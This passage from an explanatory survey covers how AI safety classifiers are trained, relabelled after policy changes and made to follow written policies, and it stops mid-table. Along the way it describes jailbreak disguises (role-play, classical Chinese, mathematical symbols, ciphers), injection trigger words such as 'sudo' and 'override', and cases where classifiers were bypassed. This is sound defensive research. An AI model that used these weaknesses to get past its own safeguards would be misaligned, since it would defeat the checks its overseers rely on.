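| Hard and selected easy | 98.9% | 1.5% | 97.7% | 1.7% |
| All 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.6% | 1.4% |

The hard role-play examples were mostly harmless, and training on them alone lowered recall from 97% to 89%. Adding easy examples, especially from the class that the classifier already handled well, prevented this drop. Training on the selected mixture worked only slightly better than training on all 4,000 examples for gambling and about as well for role-play, so its main advantage is that it uses fewer examples (2,740 for gambling and 2,235 for role-play).

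Synthetic examples don't always help. Markov and colleagues generated twice as many as they had in their labelled dataset and assumed that each one matched the requested label. Adding them made the classifier worse. *BARRED* (2026) checks the labels by having several language models debate whether each synthetic example fits, then sends their objections back to the generator for another attempt. Classifiers fine-tuned on the results were more accurate than general-purpose guardrails and prompted language models on four tasks, including customer-service rules and healthcare compliance. That comparison shows the value of training for a specific task, but not how much the debate contributed.

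### How many examples are enough?

A modest number of labelled examples may be enough if the starting model already handles language well. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta (2023) fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters into a classifier. They collected 13,997 labelled prompts and responses and trained on three quarters of them for 500 steps, about one pass through the data. They then adapted the classifier to ToxicChat, a dataset with its own definition of toxicity. After training on 20% of the ToxicChat training data, the classifier performed about as well as the original language model did after training on all of it.

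*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a classifier with 395 million parameters. Performance was measured by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here out of 100. The classifier scored 81.4 when trained on a quarter of the 127,465 examples and about 83 when trained on all of them.

Some categories within these totals can have very few examples. Only 89 of Llama Guard's 13,997 prompts concerned suicide and self-harm, so a few dozen good examples would have been a large addition to that category. They would have made little difference to the criminal planning category, which had 3,915 prompts.

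### Correcting labels

Adding examples won't help much if similar existing examples have the opposite label. To find wrong labels, Markov and colleagues split the training set in half, trained a classifier on each half, and used each classifier to score the other half. They audited a random sample of the items where the classifier's prediction differed from the label. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, they had all the mismatched items relabelled.

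A stronger language model can also review labels. *Protect* (2025) reports that one such model changed about 21% of the original training labels, mostly on harmless items wrongly marked as violations. Some of these changes may have been mistakes. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) used three models to relabel examples from nine safety datasets, accepted 20,133 labels on which all three agreed, and sent the rest to human experts. This saves a lot of expert time, but if all three models make the same error, it enters the training set without expert review.

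Random errors in the training labels do little damage. When Na flipped 30% of the labels, the classifier's F1 fell only from 83.0 to 80.6. The F1 of a smaller model with a different design fell from 80.0 to 75.4.

If a share e of all labels is flipped at random, the ideal classifier's score for an item changes from s to e + (1 − 2e) · s. With 30% of labels flipped, 0.9 becomes 0.66 and 0.1 becomes 0.34, but 0.5 stays at 0.5. Items remain in the same order and on the same side of a threshold of 0.5. But the highest possible score falls to 0.70, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.9 would flag nothing until someone lowered the threshold.

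Labeling errors do more harm when they go in one direction than when they go in both. If annotators mark 30% of permitted items as unwanted but label all the unwanted items correctly, an item that should score 0.30 scores 0.51 and crosses the 0.5 threshold. The errors in *Protect* were mostly of this kind, and real annotators tend to make such errors on particular topics. Na's result therefore gives little reassurance about a training set where, say, annotators marked most questions about household chemicals as unwanted.

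### Paraphrases, translations and disguises

A classifier that learns to flag a harmful question may miss the same question in French or inside a piece of fiction. To reduce such misses, developers can change the form of a training example and keep its label. Sharma and colleagues used paraphrases, translations, known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's protections) and combinations of these. Classifiers generally caught more attacks when trained with more of these transformations. With the classifiers, the model blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts built from methods absent from this part of the training, compared with 14% without the classifiers.

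Harmless training examples need the same disguises as harmful ones. If only harmful examples appear in role-play, the classifier learns to treat role-play itself as a sign of harm. Sangfor's old classifier flagged two thirds of harmless role-play prompts, as the table above shows. Ming and colleagues therefore apply each disguise to harmful and harmless requests in roughly equal numbers, and spread the harmful ones over ten categories so that the classifier doesn't connect the disguise with a single topic.

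They also tested whether the classifier had learned to recognize a disguise in general or only their own version of it. One round of training covered attacks hidden in mathematical symbols. F1 rose from 69 to 97 on test prompts from Sangfor's own traffic, and from 77 to 92 on prompts reproduced from a published attack of the same type. Most of the improvement carried over, but the lower final score suggests that the classifier learned some details specific to Sangfor's data.

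This method depends on models that can write convincing variants. Between April and June 2026, the automated process fixed 14 of 15 new threats. The one it failed to fix used a language for which little training text exists, and the models that generated the examples were weak in that language.

### Learning a keyword instead of the concept

Training rewards whatever separates the labels, even if it has nothing to do with harm. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, express the condition for this as:

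I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z)

Here z is the label and φ(x) is a surface feature of the text, such as a particular word. I is mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one variable by knowing another. When a word predicts the label much better than the writer's intent does, the model can lower its loss by relying on the word.

Their experiments concern prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in a text to make a language model abandon its task. Inserting a single word common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override", into harmless prompts raised false refusals by up to 50%, while a random technical word did not have this effect. The researchers also put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and gave it to a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned against injections. The model refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, compared with 0.5% and 4% before this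 fine-tuning. Planted instructions usually come late in a prompt, so the model had apparently learned to reject whatever came late.

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, found the same weakness in separate classifiers. They wrote 339 harmless sentences containing words typical of injections, such as a question about whether to ignore a warning in some code. The four open-source classifiers they tested each wrongly flagged more than 40% of these sentences.

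To correct their classifier's bias against certain words, Li and Liu fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be a prompt injection, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless examples using the flagged tokens, added them to the training data and retrained the classifier. The data already contained 61,089 harmless examples, so if the new ones had only raised the share of harmless data, an ideal classifier's score of 0.60 would have fallen to about 0.596.

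The finished classifier averaged over 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary harmless text and harmless text with trigger words, well ahead of the best open-source alternative. The rest of its training data also differed from that of the other classifiers, so its lead can't be attributed to the 1,000 examples alone. *CAPTURE* (2025) extends the approach to particular uses by creating harmless examples with trigger words for separate subjects, such as programming and films.

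Checking single tokens works less well for other categories. A slur may count as unwanted on its own, and a one-word test can't reveal a bias about position or a longer phrase. Markov and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, deleting words from flagged training examples for as long as the score stayed above 0.8 and then examining what was left. The average example shrank from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe, and the others revealed faults, such as a full stop raising the score. Testers working by hand also found that the "#" symbol raised hate scores, probably because much of the hateful training text came from tweets.

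### Losing accuracy elsewhere

Even well-made additions to the training data can harm performance on unrelated content, as happened with graphic violence in Markov and colleagues' experiment. A round of training on gambling also lowered the F1 of Sangfor's classifier on a public moderation benchmark from 77.8 to 73.8, although none of the new examples were meant to affect the content it covers. Most of the loss disappeared in the next round.

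Performance can drop further when the changes are larger. In *Poly-Guard*, the F1 score of Meta's Llama Guard rose from 50 to 61 on social media messages between its second and third versions, but fell from 51 to 14 on harmful requests for code. The versions differ in more than their training examples, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the data. Still, a team that upgraded because of the social media result would have lost protection against harmful code requests.

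The usual way to prevent a classifier from forgetting its earlier training is to keep training it on the old material. Ming and colleagues start again from the base model in every round and use all the examples retained from earlier rounds. Their first round taught the classifier to recognise harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese. Its F1 on these requests was 96.7 after that round and still 96.2 five rounds later. Because each round starts from the base model, weight changes from a failed round don't carry over to the next.

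Old training examples preserve the classifier's performance only on the threats they cover. In two rounds, Ming and colleagues added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts and penalised misses more heavily than false positives. In the role-play round, this stage raised F1 on every threat the classifier had already been trained on, but F1 on the mathematical disguise, which wasn't yet in the training data, fell from 73 to 69.

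## How does a rewritten definition take effect in a classifier that must be retrained?

Suppose the developers find that their definition forbids the student's question about bleach and ammonia, so they add a sentence permitting questions about household safety. The classifier will keep flagging the question until they change the labels on its training examples and retrain it. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) points out the same limitation in guardrail models from OpenAI, Google and Ai2, which have fixed categories of harm.

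Social networks faced this problem before chatbots did. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) gives the example of political advertising, whose definition often changes. A new definition can make an advertisement for solar panels count as political, and the platform may then have to retrain several classifiers. If it can't do so quickly, it has to apply the new policy late, apply it immediately and make mistakes, or send much of the work to human reviewers.

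### Five kinds of edit

The kind of edit determines how much relabelling a rewrite requires. For example, a chatbot that discusses films might have the rule "Flag any text that reveals how a film ends."

| Edit | The rule afterwards | Labels that may have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Widening | Flag any text that reveals how a film or television series ends. | Some permitted examples become unwanted |
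| Narrowing | Flag any text that reveals how a film released in the past year ends. | Some unwanted examples become permitted |
| Adding an exception | Flag any text that reveals how a film ends, unless the user asked for the ending. | Some unwanted examples become permitted |
| Splitting into tiers | Block text that reveals the ending of a film still in cinemas. Put a warning on text that reveals any other film's ending. | Every unwanted example needs a tier |
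| Adding a worked example | Flag any text that reveals how a film ends. "You know the ship sinks" counts. | Only examples that annotators had disputed or misread |

If the rewrite only widens the definition, every "unwanted" label is still correct, so the developers only have to check the examples labeled permitted. They only have to check the unwanted ones if it narrows the definition instead. This particular narrowing also makes some labels depend on a release date, and those labels go out of date even if nobody edits the rule again.

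An exception may depend on something that annotators never recorded. If the training set contains the chatbot's answers without the users' questions, nobody can tell which users asked for the ending, and the developers will need new examples.

A definition's tiers can shape the training data without appearing in the classifier's output. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a free-to-download input classifier whose developers generate its training data from a constitution with four risk tiers. The classifier labels inputs only as safe or unsafe. The tiers determine how much harmless content related to each topic goes into the training set: a little for chemical weapons, and much more for drugs or fraud, which people have many legitimate reasons to ask about.

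### From a constitution to a training set

Sharma and colleagues published the constitution for their chemical-weapons classifiers, so readers can trace a definition into the training data. The restricted list covers acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponising any chemical in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as well as getting around the controls on buying these chemicals. Three other lists describe what the classifiers should allow: harmless chemistry, harmless content on other subjects, and harmful content unrelated to chemistry. The student's question would come under the safe handling of everyday chemicals.

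Some permitted entries seem to have been deliberately worded like the restricted ones. The restricted list includes release systems, scaling up production and concentrating an agent, while the permitted lists include release systems for a computer program, scaling up agriculture and increasing your concentration at work.

A language model then writes queries for the entries on the lists, and both harmful and harmless answers to those queries. Sharma and colleagues use a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Even this model sometimes refuses, so another language model filters out the refusals. Otherwise a refusal could be included among the harmful answers and teach the output classifier to flag refusals.

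The developers next expand the set of examples with the paraphrases, translations and disguises described in the previous section. They add a fixed pool of harmless text collected from contractors, not from users' conversations. Then they fine-tune the classifiers and choose new thresholds, since the old thresholds were suited to the old classifiers' scores.

Each generated example gets its label from the entry it was written for, so if the developers move an entry from the restricted list to a permitted one, the next batch of examples has the new label. But the label is accurate only if the generating model interprets the entry correctly. One permitted entry is "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons", while the restricted list covers any conversation about producing a Schedule 1 chemical. A sentence on the history of nerve-agent production seems to fit both, and the lists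 don't specify which takes precedence.

The lists also aren't the whole definition. The input classifier reads each conversation inside a fixed set of task instructions. These include a rule, found on none of the lists, to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher, whatever the hidden message is. Sharma and colleagues say that people can understand the classifiers' intended behaviour by examining the constitution's categories, but someone who did only that would miss this rule. Developers who rewrite a constitution also need to check instructions like these, or they will train the classifier on new labels with old instructions.

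### Why the permitted lists matter

A person could apply this definition without the permitted lists, because anything not on the restricted list is allowed. But the classifier learns only from examples, and without a permitted entry on household chemicals, its training data may contain hardly any examples about them.

Sharma and colleagues say permitted categories are essential for limiting wrongful refusals. Their main evidence is the 40% gain in robustness described in the previous section. The classifiers trained without the permitted lists still had the fixed pool of harmless text, so general harmless text evidently can't replace examples chosen to mark the boundary.

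The experiment removed either all of the permitted lists or one whole list at a time, so it doesn't show what developers would gain from adding a single entry. The closest evidence comes from preliminary experiments, in which the researchers found topics that an earlier version refused too often, added them to the permitted lists and retrained. They report that this could reduce false positives, but give no figures.

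### Switching to a new constitution

The prototype that Sharma and colleagues opened to attackers used a constitution covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They later improved the method and used it with two constitutions, one on the same broad subject and one on chemical weapons only.

| System | Subject of the constitution | Effect on Claude.ai traffic |
|---|---|---|
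| Prototype | All four kinds of weapon | About 44% refused |
| Improved method | All four kinds of weapon | False positive rate of about 1.74% |
| Improved method | Chemical weapons only | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |

Most of the drop from 44% happened while the subject stayed the same, so the chemical-weapons constitution doesn't explain all of it. The improved method had a much longer permitted list, recalibrated thresholds and more kinds of disguise in the training data, and the paper doesn't separate their effects.

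The last two rows come closer to isolating a change of definition. The narrower constitution seems to have inconvenienced fewer users, as you would expect. The comparison is still rough, because one figure is a false positive rate and the other is an increase over an unguarded model. The training data also differed, since only the classifiers for the broader constitution trained on attacks written by a language model. The increase of 0.38 percentage points amounts to 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, which Anthropic says was not statistically significant.

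The effect was larger for people asking about chemistry. Of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the guarded model refused 3.6%, and the new classifiers blocked another 3.4%.

Sharma and colleagues tested their method with a second constitution, and it worked, at least for a closely related subject. They also say that updating the constitution allows rapid adaptation to new threats, including AI models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, but they trained no classifier for that threat. They say they quickly adapted the classifiers to weaknesses found during development, without collecting data by hand, but they don't report how long this took or how well it worked.

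Anthropic makes a similar claim about covering new attacks as people discover them. But during its public demonstration in February 2025, it deliberately left the classifiers unchanged even after participants got past them, so the demonstration didn't test that claim either.

The paper doesn't test whether editing one entry and retraining changes the verdicts there and leaves the others the same, which would be the most useful experiment for someone with a single bad clause. Anthropic has since used the method for a deployed model, although Cunningham and colleagues now call the separate input and output classifiers the "last-generation" design. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote its biology constitution to include detailed exemptions for benign uses, developed new training data from it and retrained the classifier.

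### Revising guidelines and relabelling by hand

When people do the labelling, the developers revise the annotators' guidelines, and the annotators apply the new version to new examples and, ideally, to the old ones. A label records a judgement under one definition, so an item can need a new label when the definition changes. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which describes a Google image classifier, gives examples from an existing dataset. The pictures had been labelled sexual, violent or illegal, but annotators who applied Google's policies found that they violated none of the corresponding rules.

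According to *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), relabelling old data after the guidelines change is often impractical. Platforms may then end up training on labels from several versions of a policy.

In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that four exceptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts in a dataset of 50,000, or 20%. They had collected the posts from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, and expert moderators had sorted them into four levels of risk for stirring up hostility between men and women. Experts then wrote the exceptions, including one for people who are sad about a lost relationship and one for factual statements about a single individual. The researchers built the dataset to study policy changes, so an ordinary edit may well affect fewer posts.

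A fine-tuned language model had an average precision of 77.2% and an average recall of 76.6% across the four levels under the original policy. Under the revised policy, these fell to 65.1% and 65.6%. Lu and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the model on the revised labels. If they didn't, a rough calculation suggests it would be right on about 61% to 66% of posts. It would still be right on about 77% of the posts whose labels stayed the same, and those correct answers would cover about 61% of all posts. It would also be right wherever an old mistake matched the new label, which could add up to five percentage points. The reported recall is within that range, so a lack of retraining could explain nearly all of the loss.

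Relabelling needs to be checked, because annotators who have used one rule for months may keep applying it from habit. The moderators at Xiaohongshu worked in five rounds. In each round, reviewers checked a random 10% of the labels without seeing the original verdicts, and the moderators had to redo the work unless agreement was above 95%.

### Finding the examples an edit affects

Developers can avoid rereading the whole training set. If the edit only widens or only narrows the definition, they may be able to skip one class of examples. Records of why each example was included can narrow the search further. The constitution in *HaloGuard 1.0* has 2,940 subcategories, which the developers use to generate examples and trace failures. The entry on arson lists fire investigation as a topic the classifier might confuse with arson. If the developers changed their rule on arson, they could review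 the examples from that entry and its harmless counterparts instead of searching all 1.26 million records.

Older datasets rarely have such detailed records. Lu and colleagues recommend two searches that work without them. The first takes a batch of typical items affected by the new rule and finds examples with similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). The second searches for keywords, such as the people or things the new rule mentions. Moderators then read the results and decide which labels to change. They keep a record of each version so they can trace later errors to a particular revision.

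A language model can help find cases that both searches miss. The developers have it label every remaining example twice, once with the old definition in its instructions and once with the new one, and experts read only the examples whose labels differ. Language models can give different answers to identical instructions, so the developers can also run the old definition a second time. If 2% of the labels differ between the two runs of the old definition, and 7% differ between the old definition and the new one, most of that 7% probably comes from the edit.

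The experts should also read a random sample of the remaining examples. If they read 300 and find none that the edit affects, they can be about 95% confident that it affects less than 1% of the remainder. But 1% of 40,000 examples is 400, which may be enough to matter if they all concern the same topic.

### When old labels stay in the training set

Rewriting the definition may have no visible effect if the developers add examples that follow the new definition but leave the old labels in place. Suppose 4,500 questions about household chemicals are labeled "unwanted" in the training set. The new definition permits them all, so the developers add 1,500 similar questions labeled "permitted" and retrain.

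If the classifier can't tell the old questions from the new ones, it has to give them all the same score, s. Their total cross-entropy loss is:

L(s) = −4,500 · ln(s) − 1,500 · ln(1 − s)

This is smallest when s = 4,500 / 6,000 = 0.75, the same score that the ideal classifier in the previous section would give. Because 0.75 is above the threshold of 0.5, the classifier keeps flagging the student's question, even though the definition now permits it.

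The developers can bring the score down in three ways.

| Remedy | Examples needed to get below 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Add more permitted examples | More than 3,000 |
| Delete old examples | More than 3,000 |
| Relabel old examples as permitted | More than 1,500 |

Relabelling is twice as effective per example because each correction removes an unwanted example and adds a permitted one. It also keeps the variety of the old data. Deleting is better if nobody can work out the correct label, as with film endings that users may or may not have asked for. If the developers only added examples, they would need another 39,000 to bring the score down to 0.10.

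The effect of old labels depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the student's question already passes with a score of 0.75. But if the developers had widened the definition, so that the 4,500 old examples labeled "permitted" should now be labeled "unwanted", the classifier would need more than 40,500 new unwanted examples at that threshold before it flagged anything in the group.

Old labels are especially easy to overlook in a pool of harmless text, because developers usually treat the whole pool as permitted. Generating new examples from a rewritten constitution doesn't change the pool, so if the new definition forbids more than the old one, developers have to search the pool for content that is now forbidden.

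A real classifier may be able to tell the old examples from the new ones. If users wrote the old questions and a language model wrote the new ones, the classifier may learn to pass tidy, well-punctuated questions and keep flagging hurried ones. This problem is harder to notice because the classifier would do very well on a test written by the same language model while still blocking the student's question. Relabelling the users' questions removes this shortcut.

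The old definition can also remain in the weights if developers continue training the existing classifier. Ming and colleagues avoid this by starting again from the base model in every round, but retraining can change verdicts that have nothing to do with the edit. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research by Gomez and colleagues which found that moderation classifiers with similar accuracy can label the same item differently because of minor development choices, such as the random seed. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices made during training. To estimate how many verdicts change through retraining alone, developers can retrain once on the old labels with a different seed and count the changes. If training on the new labels changes about as many verdicts on items the edit doesn't cover, the edit probably didn't cause those changes.

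## Can a classifier follow a new definition without retraining?

A policy-adaptive classifier reads the definition along with each item, so the developers' new sentence about household safety would apply to the student's next question. In published tests, these classifiers often follow new rules, but they do much worse when a rule contradicts what they learned about harm in training.

### From definition to verdict

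Developers who use OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, put the definition in the system message, which normally holds a language model's standing instructions, and the content to be classified in the user message. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with ROOST, a maker of open-source safety tools, explains that the model first reasons about the definition and then gives a verdict in the format the developers chose. The verdict can be a single digit, or it can include the rule that the content breaks and a short explanation.

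Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard*, describe a family of classifiers for text and images built at the Chinese company Ant Group. They write the task as:

f(x, P) → (y, z, c)

Here x is the content and P is the list of rules in force. The classifier returns a verdict y, optional written reasoning z, and the name c of the rule that the content breaks. If no rule in P covers the content, the correct verdict is "safe" even if the content is harmful, because otherwise the developers couldn't permit anything by editing the rules.

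SingGuard has three modes. In slow mode, it checks the rules one at a time, marks each as hit, not hit or not applicable, and then gives its final verdict. In fast mode, it gives the verdict straight away. In hybrid mode, it starts with "safe" or "unsafe" and calculates its confidence in that word:

s = p(chosen word) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe))

If the probabilities are 0.57 for "unsafe" and 0.38 for "safe", s is 0.60. That is below a cut-off of 0.9, so the classifier would check the rules before deciding. If its initial prediction is confident but wrong, it skips the check.

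A classifier's written reasoning can help a reviewer find the policy clause behind a verdict, but it isn't a reliable record of how the classifier reached that verdict. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given.

### Training a model to obey the text

Ordinary labelled examples don't teach a model to use the definition. Suppose every training example includes a rule against threats, and every threat is labelled unwanted. The model can get all the labels right by recognising threats and ignoring the rule. To prevent this, developers train the model on the same content under definitions that require opposite labels.

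The cross-entropy loss shows why this works. If an item appears equally often with each label, a model that ignores the definition can do no better than to score it 0.5, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, per example. A model that uses the definition can bring the loss close to zero. If only 5% of the item's appearances had the reversed label, a model could ignore the definition and still average a loss of about 0.20, so training would give it much less incentive to use the definition.

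Bai and colleagues make such examples by taking a labelled item and changing the rules shown beside it. They may show the full list, part of it, a single irrelevant rule or a reworded version. They also edit rules, for instance by adding an exemption, and relabel the item to match. A language model also writes some new rules, such as a ban on certain behaviour in a sports scenario. Other models check that each new rule is general enough and that the label follows from it.

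Fine-tuning on these examples left a problem. SingGuard begins its answer with "safe" or "unsafe", and the reasoning that followed tended to justify this first word, even when it was wrong. The researchers therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers for each item and training favours the better ones. Each answer gets a reward:

R = 0.8 · R_binary + 0.2 · R_category

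The first term rewards the right final verdict, and the second rewards naming the right rule. The update excludes the first word, so the reward changes the model's reasoning and conclusion without tying the conclusion to its opening guess. In the researchers' test with changing rules, accuracy was 70.9% after fine-tuning and 74.2% after reinforcement learning with slow mode. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, scored 64.7%.

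*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which describes a text classifier from Alibaba, adds a safeguard against bad training examples. A language model drafts rules meant either to keep or to reverse an item's original verdict. If the model wrote the verdict at the same time, it might invent a justification for a badly drafted rule. The developers therefore have it judge the item in a separate step, using the content and the finished rules. A second model checks the result, and the developers discard any example on which the two models disagree.

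A model can also learn shortcuts from the position of the rules. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) describes a training set of 40,000 records designed so that the model wouldn't see the same list of rules twice. The classifier must also give the number of every rule that an item breaks, which makes it harder to succeed by relying on a general sense of harm.

All three teams rely heavily on language models to write or check their training data, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that checking with several models can't fully remove those models' biases.

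### Reasoning without writing it out

Writing out its reasoning slows a classifier down, so Li, Zhao and Xiao tried to keep the benefits of reasoning without the text. They had a larger model write an analysis of the user's intent, an analysis of the relevant rules, and a verdict. They then trained a smaller model to replace the two analyses with a few latent tokens. A latent token is a list of numbers from inside the model, which the model uses as its next input in place of a word.

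The model might not learn to put anything useful in these numbers on its own, so the researchers train it to reconstruct a summary of each analysis from them. They also train its internal state just before the verdict to match that of a teacher model that reasons in words. Without this matching, accuracy fell by nearly 20 percentage points.

With 10 latent tokens, the 4-billion-parameter classifier averaged 84.5% accuracy and an F1 of 77.9% on policy-following benchmarks. This result doesn't show how well the classifier handles unfamiliar definitions, because its training included data from the same sources as the benchmarks. The verdict still names the broken rules, but a reviewer can no longer read the reasoning behind it.

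### How accurate is gpt-oss-safeguard?

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Both are fine-tuned from its general gpt-oss models. OpenAI compared them with Safety Reasoner, its internal classifier, and gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model.

In the first test, each model received several policies at once. An item counted as correct only if the model's verdicts matched the carefully checked labels (the gold set) for every policy. The other two tests used public datasets, ToxicChat and the moderation dataset that Markov and colleagues released in 2022.

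| Model | Every policy correct | F1, 2022 dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

Scores in the first column are much lower mainly because a model must judge every policy correctly to get credit. If a model judges each policy correctly with probability a, and its errors on different policies are independent, it gets all k policies right with probability aᵏ. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies. If there were 10, a score of 46.3% would correspond to about 92.6% accuracy on each policy, and the base model's 32.5% to about 89.4%. The 14-point gap in the table could therefore come from a difference of about three points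 per policy.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a confusing item may cause mistakes on several policies at once. In that case, the accuracy on each policy would be lower than these estimates. The calculation shows only that 46.3% doesn't mean the model gets more than half of its individual verdicts wrong.

F1 is easier to score highly on because it combines precision and recall across all items, so a model can make many mistakes and still score over 80%. The public tests also used different definitions. For the 2022 dataset, OpenAI supplied its internal policies, with one adapted to account for later changes. For ToxicChat, it wrote a short prompt based on some of its policies. A model that followed this prompt perfectly could still lose points where the prompt differed from the definition ToxicChat's annotators used.

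Training a model to follow policies clearly helped on OpenAI's own test, where both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard beat their base models by more than 11 points. The smaller version's lead of 0.4 points over gpt-5-thinking could easily be chance. On ToxicChat, gpt-5-thinking did slightly better than both versions. OpenAI doesn't say whether its models had seen the test policies in training, so the scores in the first column may be partly due to that.

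*YuFeng-XGuard* tested the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard on the same two public datasets, using Alibaba's annotation standards as the policy. The model's F1 was 80.5% on the 2022 dataset and 71.0% on ToxicChat, the latter nearly nine points below OpenAI's result. Other settings may have differed, but the gap suggests that the policy text can affect F1 more than the choice between most of the models in the table.

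### What counts as an unseen definition?

In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) claim that their classifier can follow a new definition without retraining. They built it at the games company Roblox and tested it on 2,872 examples that experts had labelled under Roblox's own categories, such as asking for donations or directing users to other platforms. It reached an F1 of 79.6%, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o and 3.5% for Llama Guard 3.

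But these categories weren't new to the classifier. The researchers had generated 173,831 of its training examples from a policy document that covered all of Roblox's safety categories. When they trained a version without these examples, F1 on the Roblox test fell to 20.3%. This version also had 45% less training data, but its F1 on ToxicChat fell only from 79.1% to 74.8%, so the smaller dataset probably doesn't explain most of the drop on the Roblox test. The Roblox result is good evidence for training on synthetic examples, but weak evidence that a classifier can follow a new definition without them.

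Results on datasets left out of training are more informative, but mixed. Of the seven models tested, the Roblox classifier trained on its full data had the best F1 on ToxicChat but the worst on the 2022 OpenAI dataset, at 70.3%. Both datasets mostly concern familiar harms such as hate and harassment, so a classifier could do fairly well on them without relying much on the definition supplied.

### New rules and changed rules

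Alibaba's developers ran two tests that depend more directly on whether the classifier uses the written rules. In one, they added new rules for an online shop, such as a ban on items that infringe intellectual property. In the other, they widened or narrowed the classifier's existing categories.

| Model | New rules: recall | New rules: precision | Changed rules: recall | Changed rules: precision |
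|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 64% | 99% | 95% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B without reasoning | 32% | 99% | 4% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 86% | 100% | 96% | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 91% | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 84% | 99% | 89% | 65% |

When a rule was new, the models rarely flagged permitted content, but some missed many violations. When the developers changed an existing category, most models caught nearly all the violations but also flagged a lot of permitted content. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 67%. If the test had equal numbers of unwanted and permitted items, that is hardly better than flagging every item, which would give a precision of 50% and an F1 of 67%.

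This second kind of failure matters most for the student's question. Permitting household safety questions narrows a category that the model already associates with danger, and the models in this test often kept flagging content that the new definition allowed.

YuFeng-XGuard did well, but it had trained on the same kinds of change that the test used, though the specific rules may have been new to it. Its developers also ran the comparison, and gpt-oss-safeguard might have done better with a policy written in the style OpenAI recommends.

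The general Qwen3 models were not specially trained as classifiers, but with written reasoning they matched or beat YuFeng-XGuard on new rules. The larger model also did slightly better than YuFeng-XGuard on changed rules. A team that only needs to judge a small amount of content could therefore start with a general reasoning model and test whether a specialised classifier does better.

### When guardrail training makes things worse

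Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* that even moderate success against a general model was difficult to achieve. They collected 62 pairs of nearly identical images. One image in each pair showed something commonly considered unsafe. In the other, an image editor had removed only the offending part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled the images under five policies, which ranged from allowing everything to banning even a kiss.

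Each model's score was its average F1 across the policies, except that the researchers used accuracy instead of F1 for the most permissive policy, which had no unwanted images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model, scored 48.7. All six existing guardrail models scored lower, including LlavaGuard-7B at 44.2 and QwenGuard-7B at 32.8.

Fine-tuning on one policy seems to have taught these models that policy but made them worse at applying others. The clearest evidence comes from a model fine-tuned only on the policy that allowed everything. It scored 100 on that policy and zero on the other four because it had learned to call every image safe. QwenGuard-7B had also lost some of its ability to follow ordinary instructions. When given a picture of a street and a multiple-choice question about the number of oncoming cars, it returned a safety assessment.

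Piao and colleagues then trained a classifier on QwenGuard-7B's data using reinforcement learning. It scored 45.6, much better than QwenGuard-7B but below the general model. Training on pairs of original and edited images raised the score to 49.4. This is 0.75 points above the general model, but the difference could be due to chance because the test had only 62 pairs.

Even the higher scores on individual policies may not mean that a model followed those policies. Under the strictest policy, 59% of the images were unwanted, so a classifier that flagged everything would get an F1 of 74, which is higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score of 70.

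### Falling back on a learned idea of harm

The rules supplied to a classifier can conflict with what it learned about harm in training. In a rough model of this conflict, the content and the rules each add to the log-odds of the classifier's score. A harmless-looking request might contribute −3 and a rule that forbids it +2. The total of −1 gives a score of 0.27, so the classifier passes the request despite the rule. If training raised the rule's contribution to +4, the score would be 0.73. Training on opposite verdicts is meant to increase the rules' contribution.

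Bai and colleagues measured how often a classifier follows a new definition without retraining, using 2,000 items in four equal groups. The content was either harmful or harmless by ordinary standards, and the supplied rules either forbade it or didn't cover it. Each list of rules also included irrelevant ones as distractions.

| Content by ordinary standards | Supplied rules | Correct verdict | Qwen3-VL-8B accuracy | SingGuard accuracy (slow mode) |
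|---|---|---|---|---|
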